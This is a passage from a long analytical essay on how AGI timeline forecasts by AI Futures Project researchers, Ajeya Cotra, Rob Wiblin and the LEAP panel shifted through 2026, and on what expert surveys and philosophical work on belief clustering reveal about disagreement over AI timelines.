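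A single belief moved the model's date by years, but Lifland's own median for automated coding moved only about half as far, from 2030 to early 2032. The old model had given 2027 or 2028, and he had already added a couple of years to allow for mistakes or omissions in it, so he had less to change when someone found errors.

### Earlier dates in 2026

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the evidence was mostly about what AI could do. According to AI Futures Project, both men had previously assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work at 80% success to one year.

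Of Kokotajlo's two changes, the faster doubling rate seems to have mattered more than the lower horizon requirement. The best measured horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours at the time. With 2,000 hours in a working year, reaching three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens this by 9 months, while keeping it at three years and using the faster rate shortens it by 18. This is a simple extrapolation, and the group's model is more complicated because progress in it can accelerate.

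Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because the two men now expected AI to automate coding sooner. They barely changed their estimates of how long the remaining progress would take.

People with short timelines can change their minds a great deal without changing their dates by many years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an Automated Coder a year and a half earlier, which cut his expected wait by nearly 40%. Lifland's ten-year revision in 2022 had cut his expected wait for AGI by only about a quarter.

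In the summer, the AI Futures Project replaced much of its method. It reports that its dates became only slightly earlier and that it grew somewhat more confident in them. The group had worried that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so it added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a date of spring 2028, close to his April median.

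Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods agreed, but the agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs. The authors admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

In November, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic became the biggest reason this group moved its dates earlier again. A year before, the group had moved its dates later because of much the same belief, about how much AI accelerates research while people are still needed. That belief is a crux for the group, since its forecasts have moved in both directions in response to it, while the core claim of *AI 2027* has stayed the same.

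### Cotra's revisions since 2020

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote one of the most influential AGI forecasts of the early 2020s, a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors". It estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median was about 2050.

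In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she no longer thought such AI would need to learn new skills efficiently, an ability she had expected to take a lot of compute to train. She still saw little evidence that it could be trained with little compute, but she had come to think that AI could transform the world without it, by automating enough AI research to speed up everything else.

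She also found that computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. In her model, effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, so a tenfold error shifted her forecast by less than two years.

Her estimate of algorithmic progress was a far more serious error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with what happened over the next five years. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said openly that she had researched this part of the model least.

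The gap between the AI of 2020 and her estimates for AGI was around twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates, the consequences of the error are easy to work out:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All the figures corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

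Correcting one number accounts for nearly all of the change in Ajeya Cotra's forecast. Keeping only the most plausible of her biological comparisons hardly changes the forecast, although critics attacked those comparisons, one of which counted all the computation in the brains of every animal that has ever lived. In 2025 John Crox put updated figures into Tom Davidson's extension of her model, and its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030.

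A single answer can therefore change a real forecast a lot if its effect compounds, as Kwa found in the AI Futures Project's model.

In her more recent forecasts, by contrast, a large surprise did not change the important number, her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In January 2026 she put that probability at 10% and predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she raised her time horizon guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours but kept the 10%. She explained that research also takes judgement and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than people.

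Her figure stayed at 10%, but her view of it shifted somewhat. Other forecasters had told her it was too high, and the new evidence made it feel about right again. Her caution has held up fairly well. METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is much closer to her January prediction than to her revised one, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

### Five surprises worth about a year

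Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made an unusually explicit list of what had and hadn't changed his mind. In January 2026, he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it would begin to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded in July, he moved both dates about a year earlier.

He named five reasons. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year sooner than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had predicted. Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work. Anthropic's Mythos model had put progress about three months ahead of schedule. Finally, he had believed that many of the gains in 2025 came from letting models use more and more computation on each answer, which might have become too expensive. But an analysis by Redwood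 Research suggested that the cost of AI on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of human labour.

But AI was still bad at messy work. AI agents were running a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and both businesses were losing money. The café's agent had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Together, the five encouraging surprises and this discouraging one moved his date by one year, which fits the claim that one answer seldom moves a date much.

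Wiblin didn't count the growth of time horizons as a reason to change his date, because he had already expected them to double every four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, so the same trend was a main reason they changed their dates. How much a result should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected, so two reasonable people can respond differently to the same chart even if they agree about what it means.

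He also listed what he considers the four biggest cruxes between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years:

- how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people
- whether it lacks some crucial ability that current methods can't easily train
- how far practice on checkable tasks improves its performance on other tasks
- whether a shortage of computation would hold back automated research

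None of these questions had been settled by July, but he moved his date earlier because progress had been faster than he expected. Faster progress is a reason for an earlier date whatever the answers are, and it gives people who disagree about the questions no reason to agree.

### When both camps move

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has pointed out that even "long" timelines have become remarkably short. Toby Ord summarises her argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and a long one meant seeing no sign of AGI in the next 30. Now some people expect AGI within five years, and many who argue for long timelines say 10 or 20.

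The two camps are fewer years apart than they used to be, but the ratio between their timelines is about the same. People with long timelines still expect to wait at least two or three times as long as people with short ones.

One would expect this if both sides reasoned well about the same evidence. Suppose one person gives AGI within ten years a 40% chance and another gives it 5%. They then see progress that both consider three times as likely if AGI is coming within that period than if it isn't. The first should go up to 67% and the second to 14%. Both have tripled their odds, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 35 percentage points to 53. Their estimates would converge only after much more shared evidence.

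Individual forecasters don't always move with their camp. Ord notes that after 2023 Kokotajlo's dates moved later while Ege Erdil's moved earlier, so for a time they were converging. Kokotajlo has since moved earlier again. The gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland shrank from 31 years to 3 while both were following the same field and eventually building the same model. Eight weeks of debate in the 2023 study produced far less convergence. But two people who choose to work together are hardly a typical pair of opponents, and Lifland did nearly all of the moving.

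### A panel that answered the same question twice

Changes in a survey's median can be misleading because different people may have answered each time. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Some of that shift could reflect who took part.

LEAP avoids this problem by returning to the same panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each participant assigned probabilities to the levels, which together give that person's expected score.

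Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier score. Another 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The average moved up only a little:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

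Superforecasters moved most, and the gap between them and the experts halved, while the gap between the experts and the public grew. The level that superforecasters most often thought likeliest changed from that of credit cards in 2025 to that of electricity in 2026.

The 74% makes opinions look more stable than they were. One whole point separates credit cards from electricity, so somebody could change their view of AI considerably and still be counted as unchanged. About one person in nine became much less impressed with AI over these nine months, even though useful coding agents arrived and AI companies' revenue rose sharply. The question also concerns AI's importance rather than the date of AGI, and a person could raise one forecast without changing the other.

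### A prize problem solved 14 years before the deadline

In 2025 LEAP also asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The event in LEAP's question had probably happened earlier, since OpenAI released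 a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

The optimists were right, but a solution within roughly a year should have surprised them too. If the chance was the same every year until 2040, their 81% works out at about 10% a year, and the 30% forecast at about 2%. A solution that early was therefore more than four times as likely on the optimists' view. Someone who had been undecided between the two views should now be over 80% confident in the optimists' view of AI and mathematics.

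Even people who follow AI closely hadn't expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters still put a proof in 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the result a huge surprise even after OpenAI's announcement on 6 October of 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem. In January, Cotra had been about 80% sure that by the end of the year AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

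How far the proof should move a person's AGI date depends on why they doubted the proof would come. One expert may have given it a 30% chance because she thought AI could only recombine what people had already written. She has lost a general reason for expecting AGI late, so her date should move a lot. Another may have given the same 30% because he thought these problems might defeat everyone until 2040. He has learned something about mathematics but much less about whether AI can run a café, so his date should move less.

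Yudkowsky thinks the result matters well beyond mathematics because the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. That is a strong reason to expect faster AI research, but a weaker reason to expect faster progress on work whose results are hard to test, where the models' remaining weaknesses seem to be concentrated. Wiblin had decided in July to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, and he had not moved his date when an OpenAI model earlier disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. He said he would change his mind if models began to have flashes of insight that recast a whole problem, because nobody trains them directly to do that. We can't tell from a verified proof alone whether Claude had such an insight, or how much of the direction came from Alpöge.

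LEAP's AGI forecasts date from the spring and Wiblin's from the summer, so neither reflects the proof. In his comment, Yudkowsky warns of danger in the "unpredictably immediate future" but gives no new date. LEAP could complete the test by asking the same experts for their AGI dates again. If experts gave late dates because they doubted AI's mathematical ability, those who gave 30% or less should now move their dates further than those who gave 81% or more.

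## What surveys show about which beliefs go together

Finding out whether the experts who doubted AI's mathematical ability also expect AGI late requires comparing the same people's answers to different questions. Few surveys of AI experts report such comparisons. The most detailed comparisons come from a 2022 survey, conducted a few months before ChatGPT's release, whose organisers didn't ask when AGI would arrive.

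### Rank correlations and principal components

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same people match, such as how strongly they agree with one statement and how strongly they agree with another. Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure, is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It uses only the order, so the step from "disagree" to "weakly disagree" doesn't have to be as large as the step from "weakly agree" to "agree".

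Suppose two yes/no questions each split a group in half, and the answers have a correlation of 0.42. Then 71% of the people who say yes to the first question also say yes to the second, compared with 29% of those who say no to the first.

Principal component analysis looks for patterns in the answers to many questions at once. The first component is the weighted sum of answers on which people differ most, and its weights show which answers go together. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component would account for nearly all the variation between people if each person's opinions all followed from a single attitude, whereas if the opinions were unrelated, many components would each account for a little.

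### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The published results, including the correlations, cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

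Respondents said how far they agreed with 32 statements. These are some of the correlations between their answers:

| First statement | Second statement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language | Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | +0.42 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | −0.38 |
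| A model trained only on text could understand language | The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | +0.30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | +0.38 |
| A model trained on images as well as text could understand language | The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | −0.28 |

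The first four rows fit the usual picture of two camps. People who thought language models could understand language also tended to believe in scaling, see progress towards AGI, and doubt that researchers would need to build in linguistic structure.

The correlations with concern about carbon footprint are more surprising. That concern is a reason to say the field focuses too much on scale, even if scaling works, because "too much" is partly a judgement about priorities. But people who worried about emissions were also less inclined to think that a model trained on images and text could understand language, which doesn't depend on how much electricity the model uses. So beliefs in this field can go together even when neither is a reason for the other.

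Many people also held combinations of beliefs that don't fit either camp. About 57% thought recent models were significant steps towards AGI, but only 17% thought scaling would solve practically any important problem in NLP. So at least roughly 40% must have believed both that large models were bringing AGI closer and that scaling them up would not be enough even for language. And 23% thought AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but didn't think AGI should be a priority for their field.

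Respondents had also guessed that 47% of their colleagues would endorse the strong claim about scaling, but few did. This was the largest error they made about one another's opinions.

### How much one component explains

Michael and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the answers together with details such as respondents' country and job. The first component, which they called "scaling maximalism", explains 11.7% of the variance. People who score high on it think that language models can understand language, don't worry much about carbon emissions, don't think the field focuses too much on scale, and see no need for linguistic structure.

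The second component explains 5.5% of the variance. People who score high on it think that AGI is important and that recent work has brought it closer, but they worry more than others about carbon. The statement about progress towards AGI, the closest to a belief about timelines, has one of the largest weights in this component but not in the first. It takes 34 components to explain 80% of the variance, and Michael and colleagues warn that people "cannot be cleanly split into these camps".

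An 11.7% share is small but well above chance. If the 101 variables in the analysis had been unrelated and equally variable, the largest component in a sample of 327 people would have explained about 2.4%. There are two reasons to think that the true bundle is somewhat tighter than these figures suggest. First, the total variance includes differences in where people live and work, which a component made up of opinions can hardly explain. Second, a single vague statement is a poor measure of what someone believes. If people who took the survey twice gave answers that correlated at only 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 between two beliefs would show up as 0.42.

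Respondents' other opinions predicted a given opinion better than any demographic detail did. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. But living in the United States can account for at most about 0.04 of the 0.42 correlation between that belief and belief in progress towards AGI.

The sample overrepresented the United States and probably Twitter users, since 37% of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined, so two respondents could give different answers only because they understood the words differently. They also suspect that some answers expressed loyalty to a known camp more than a considered belief about the statement. Many respondents may have changed their minds since 2022.

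### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and reported two clusters of beliefs. Experts in the "controllable tool" cluster think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that the risk of catastrophe is overstated, and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

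Many people agreed with statements from both clusters. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the claim that the risks are overstated 1.57 on average and the claim that we can always switch AI off 1.29. Academics gave 3.27 and 2.93. Even if the two beliefs were unrelated among everyone else, these ten responses would produce a correlation of about 0.15. Field's diagram of the clusters shows only correlations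 of at least 0.25, so the safety researchers' answers account for some of the link between the two beliefs but not all of it.

In the survey, Field asked when we *should* build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". People who wanted AGI sooner tended to see AI as a controllable tool. Their answers don't show when they expected AGI, because someone can be sure it will arrive in 2028 and still wish it never would.

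Two other statements are closer to forecasts. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and the diagram doesn't include that belief among the strongly correlated ones. So the experts' views on whether AI will be controllable seem to have been fairly separate from their views on whether current methods are enough. Forty-two percent agreed with the other statement, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field found that this belief correlated with others, but the statement combines a claim about timing with a judgement about what deserves worry.

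Field also tried to change respondents' minds by having them read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rate the same statements again. One text was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Respondents' answers barely changed, which Field takes as evidence that experts have robust and coherent worldviews. That reads too much into the result, because only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, or about 22 per text, and a short excerpt gives an expert little reason to abandon a view. The experiment was still a good idea, because if a text had changed one belief, Field could have checked whether the reader's other beliefs changed too.

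### What LEAP's results can and can't reveal

The LEAP panel is larger and more carefully chosen, but its main published results concern one question at a time. In one of these, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in forecasts to experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. Two experts would produce an even split if one thought AI would be involved in either 10% or 30% of some activity, with equal odds, and the other thought 30% or 50%. The variance within each forecast is 100, and so is the variance between the two experts' averages, 20% and 40%.

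Disagreement among experts accounted for 59% of the variation in forecasts of how much of the revenue from new drugs would come from AI-discovered ones in 2027, but only 47% for driverless taxi rides. Among the public, it accounted for 63% across all questions. These percentages don't show whether beliefs come in bundles, because they would be the same whether or not the experts who expect a lot from AI in medicine also expect a lot of driverless taxis.

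Superforecasters and experts don't divide neatly into one group that expects fast progress and another that expects slow progress. Superforecasters expected driverless cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of new-drug revenue in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

Murphy and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. They compared all six pairs of these groups on 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant. Chance alone would produce about 20. Many of the comparisons also overlap, since they involve different years or percentiles of the same question, so the excess may not reflect real differences between professions. This is evidence against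 the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are enthusiastic, though the study could have missed moderate differences because of the smaller group sizes.

### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's broadest question about progress turned out to be hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which they first reported as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

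Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, explained why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is also her best answer under the question's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Both answers differ from the 23% probability she gives rapid progress.

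Few people probably worked this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question. The public's answers may also reflect confusion, because the public expected less progress than the experts did on most questions but gave the rapid scenario a higher figure, 26%.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording. It defended the question, saying that researchers can score predictions about a vote but not opinions about whether progress was "rapid". It also said the error didn't greatly affect its main findings. Titotal accepts that the rest of the study doesn't depend on this question, but thinks we can't know which question people were answering. The suggested fix is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and to ask separately about the panel's vote.

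Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard thinks very unlikely. If the least ambitious option already assumes a lot of progress, it may push people's answers upwards.

LEAP's question about AGI dates also involves the panel's verdict, but it is less ambiguous because it asks for a probability. An expert's answer still depends partly on how quickly she thinks her colleagues will recognise AGI.

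### Where opposing arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) examined arguments instead of survey answers. They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises of five kinds: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic to find contradictory premises. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

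| Kind of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The guests mentioned facts more than anything else but rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what. Values seemed to matter more in a third debate, about AI companions and human relationships, but there were too few arguments to be sure.

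The low figures for facts call for some caution, because the method counts a disagreement only when both speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. Yann LeCun argued that AI's dangers are manageable, citing the countermeasures people have found to past technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, said that mathematical proofs about how software behaves can approach certainty but never reach it. They could accept each other's facts and still disagree about which ones matter.

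The comparison between these two men also shows how one belief can support others. By the models' estimate, four of their disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Across all the arguments about extinction, though, about two-thirds of the disagreements (12,761 of 19,499) were roots, meaning they would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The other third depended on some other disagreement. These counts are rough, since each argument appears in many pairs and the models had to estimate what would happen if the speakers agreed.

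Ten guests said that one reason they didn't fear extinction was the lack of a credible near-term path to superintelligence. They would lose that reason if they came to expect superintelligence soon.

Koçak and colleagues studied what guests said in public to an interviewer who had chosen them, and they acknowledge that the guests' private reasons may differ. They also didn't correlate beliefs across guests, so the study can't show whether, for example, those who are optimistic about jobs are also optimistic about extinction.

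### The survey that is still missing

No survey published by early December 2026 seems to have correlated people's AGI dates with their beliefs about scaling, intelligence and diffusion together. LEAP's survey in April and May came closest. Its respondents gave both AGI dates and the factors that would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't include correlations between the two. The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues compared only beliefs about AI progress with forecasts of growth.

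A survey to fill the gap would start by asking for the probability of one clearly defined milestone by several different years. People who think AGI will never come could still take part, because a rank correlation can simply put them last. The organisers would then ask about each of the other beliefs without mentioning AGI's date or what anyone ought to do:

| Belief | Possible question |
|---|---|
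| Scaling | How likely is it that today's methods, with 1,000 times the computation, would produce AGI? |
| Intelligence | How likely is it that a system could do most office jobs if it needed thousands of examples to learn each new task? |
| Missing capabilities | How many separate breakthroughs does AGI still need? |
| Diffusion | If AGI went on sale tomorrow, how many years would pass before it did half of all office work? |

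Asking about each belief in two or three ways would reduce the effect of vague wording. The organisers should also include questions logically unrelated to AGI, such as the carbon footprint of large models or the future of nuclear fusion. If predicted AGI dates correlated with those answers as strongly as with beliefs about scaling, the bundle would look much less like a chain of reasoning.

LEAP's original panel of 339 experts would be large enough to estimate the correlation between two beliefs. If the true correlation were 0.35, a survey of that size would usually find one between 0.26 and 0.44. With Field's 111 respondents, the range would be 0.19 to 0.51.

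Correlations of that size would still leave most of the variation in people's AGI dates unexplained. If each of the four beliefs correlated at 0.35 with the date and with each of the other beliefs, any one of them would account for 12% of the variation and all four together for 24%.

To test whether one belief depends on another, the survey organisers could question the same people again after a surprising event, or show a randomly chosen half of them strong new evidence about one of the beliefs, and see whether their predicted dates for AGI also change.

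## Shared cause or motivated coherence

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, those who worried about the carbon footprint of large models also tended to doubt that such models could understand language, although neither opinion is a reason for the other. This kind of pattern is much stronger in politics, and two philosophers have argued that such correlations should make partisans doubt themselves. If the argument also works for AI, people with short timelines and people with long ones should doubt themselves too.

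### The argument from political clusters

Michael Huemer, in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, makes the argument in a passage on the clustering of political beliefs. He calls two beliefs logically unrelated if neither, if true, would be evidence for or against the other. People who support gun control are much more likely to support abortion rights, although the two issues seem unrelated in this sense. Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, develops the same idea. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

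1. The beliefs in a political camp are logically unrelated.
2. They correlate strongly across people.
3. No shared evidence explains the correlation.
4. So something other than evidence probably does, such as loyalty to a group.

For the second premise, Joshi cites a survey that asked 406 people about nine issues in American politics. Views on the minimum wage and on whether the police treat African Americans unfairly correlated at 0.44, and a single component explained 44% of the variation in all nine answers. If every pair of answers were equally correlated, a component that large would require a correlation of about 0.37. By the same calculation, the main component in the survey of language researchers would require only about 0.11, although that survey also included variables such as country and job.

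The third premise needs more defence, because some people's views may go together simply because those people are good at finding the truth. Huemer replies that this would produce one cluster, not two opposite ones. Joshi gives the example of a hard physics test, where physicists' answers cluster around the truth and everyone else's are scattered. If one party were right about everything in dispute, the other would have to be reliably wrong about many unrelated things, and it is hard to see how that could happen. Joshi concludes that people who hold all of one side's views should become less confident in them.

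### How reasonable people could end up in clusters

In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a simple model. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of answering each of ten unrelated questions correctly. Some people think for themselves, while others pick a leader at random and copy all ten answers, forming clusters. Among the independent thinkers, the most common set of answers is the one with no mistakes, so anyone who is right about everything almost certainly belongs to a cluster. A random individual has a 0.6% chance of being right about all ten, but someone at the centre of one of two clusters has about a 50% chance.

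Hedden's model shows that belonging to a cluster needn't count against a person, but it doesn't justify the correlations between answers. Of 1,000 independent thinkers, about six would get everything right, and about four would give any particular set of answers with one mistake, so the true cluster would barely stand out. Their answers to different questions wouldn't correlate, because the model treats each answer as independent. The correlation comes from the people who copy others. Hedden also accepts that someone who knows only that there are two clusters should be about 50% confident in any answer on which the clusters differ.

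Copying the beliefs of people you already agree with can be sensible. Finnur Dellsén argues in *Interthematic Polarization* that disagreeing with someone on one issue is often a reason to distrust them on another. If you think somebody is wrong about climate change, their sources have probably misled them, and they may use the same sources for vaccines. In *Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2020) simulated agents who wanted the truth and could gather evidence, but who trusted each other's evidence according to how much they already agreed. The agents split into factions with correlated beliefs about unrelated topics.

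This could easily happen among AI forecasters. Forecasters who think a colleague is wrong about scaling have some reason to discount the colleague's views on hospitals, and will tend to learn about hospitals from people who agree with them about scaling. *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, a forum post, points out that tribal loyalty poorly explains correlated disagreements on narrow, technical topics that nobody uses to signal group membership. Selective trust explains them better. But that explanation also supports much of Huemer and Joshi's conclusion, since a person who reasons well at every step could end up with opinions about diffusion that depend very little on evidence about it.

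Freeborn (2024), in *Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs*, presents a model in which even ideally rational agents form factions, because their background beliefs affect how they interpret new evidence. The model assumes that the beliefs are related, so it applies to AI timelines only if views on timelines are related to the other beliefs they are bundled with.

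### Testing the premises on AI timelines

The four main beliefs behind a timeline make six pairs. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements:

| Pair | Is one belief evidence for the other? |
|---|---|
| Scaling and missing capabilities | Strongly: if a capability needs a new idea, scaling alone won't supply it |
| Intelligence and missing capabilities | Fairly strongly: if one general ability underlies the others, the gaps should close together |
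| Scaling and intelligence | Somewhat: if intelligence is efficient learning, a model that needs trillions of words has less of it |
| Missing capabilities and diffusion | Somewhat: unreliable AI spreads slowly, and AI that few people use gets little experience |
| Intelligence and diffusion | Weakly, unless a clever enough AI could organise its own adoption |
| Scaling and diffusion | Weakly: mainly because customers pay for the chips, and because both are linked to missing capabilities |

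The first premise is therefore false for several pairs and close to true only for the last two. Two beliefs can also correlate indirectly, through a third. Suppose beliefs about scaling and missing capabilities correlate at 0.6, beliefs about missing capabilities and diffusion correlate at 0.3, and beliefs about scaling and diffusion are related only through beliefs about missing capabilities. In a simple linear model, beliefs about scaling and diffusion then correlate at 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. A survey correlation of 0.18 would therefore need no further explanation, but 0.5 would.

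The second premise is least certain for the same weakly linked pairs. The closest evidence on scaling and diffusion comes from the economists in Karger and colleagues' study, whose beliefs about AI progress were only loosely related to their growth forecasts. The political argument relies on strong correlations between unrelated beliefs, and there is little sign so far of such correlations for AI timelines.

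On the third premise, people may hold a bundle because of what they have seen. A programmer who handed most of her work to AI agents this year has watched models improve and gain abilities they lacked, and a company adopt them, all at once. A hospital manager may have watched three pilot projects fail. Both are responding to evidence, but to different samples of it. Joshi rightly counts a one-sided sample as a problem too, but the obvious remedy is for the programmer and the manager to compare what they have seen.

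### Candidates for a common cause

Joshi accepts that if a single principle explained all of a camp's views, their clustering would raise no special problem. Political writers have proposed several such principles. Econlib's *Holcombe, Sowell, and Tim Urban's Ladder* mentions Thomas Sowell, who traces political disagreements to a "constrained" and an "unconstrained" vision, and George Lakoff, who traces them to unconscious beliefs about the family.

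Trust in trends is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of people's views on AI, but it can lead to different views depending on which trend someone chooses to extend. A forecaster may extend METR's time horizon trend to a working year by 2028, while an economist may extend decades of economic growth at 2 or 3% a year and conclude that AI will change little.

Trust in long theoretical arguments has a similar weakness as an explanation. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the more worried group relied on such arguments more than the sceptics did. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a ten-step argument to reach a forecast below 1%, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's case against confidence in short timelines is about as theoretical as any. Professional training looks like an even weaker explanation, since LEAP found few clear differences between economists, computer scientists and people in industry.

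Temperament may matter more. A commenter in *Ingroup deference*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that effective altruists tend to be more open than other people to "sci-fi possibilities", even before thinking much about them. Such a person might find both rapid AI research and a transformed economy easy to believe. The same openness should then show up in their forecasts about space travel or life extension, so the idea should be fairly easy to test.

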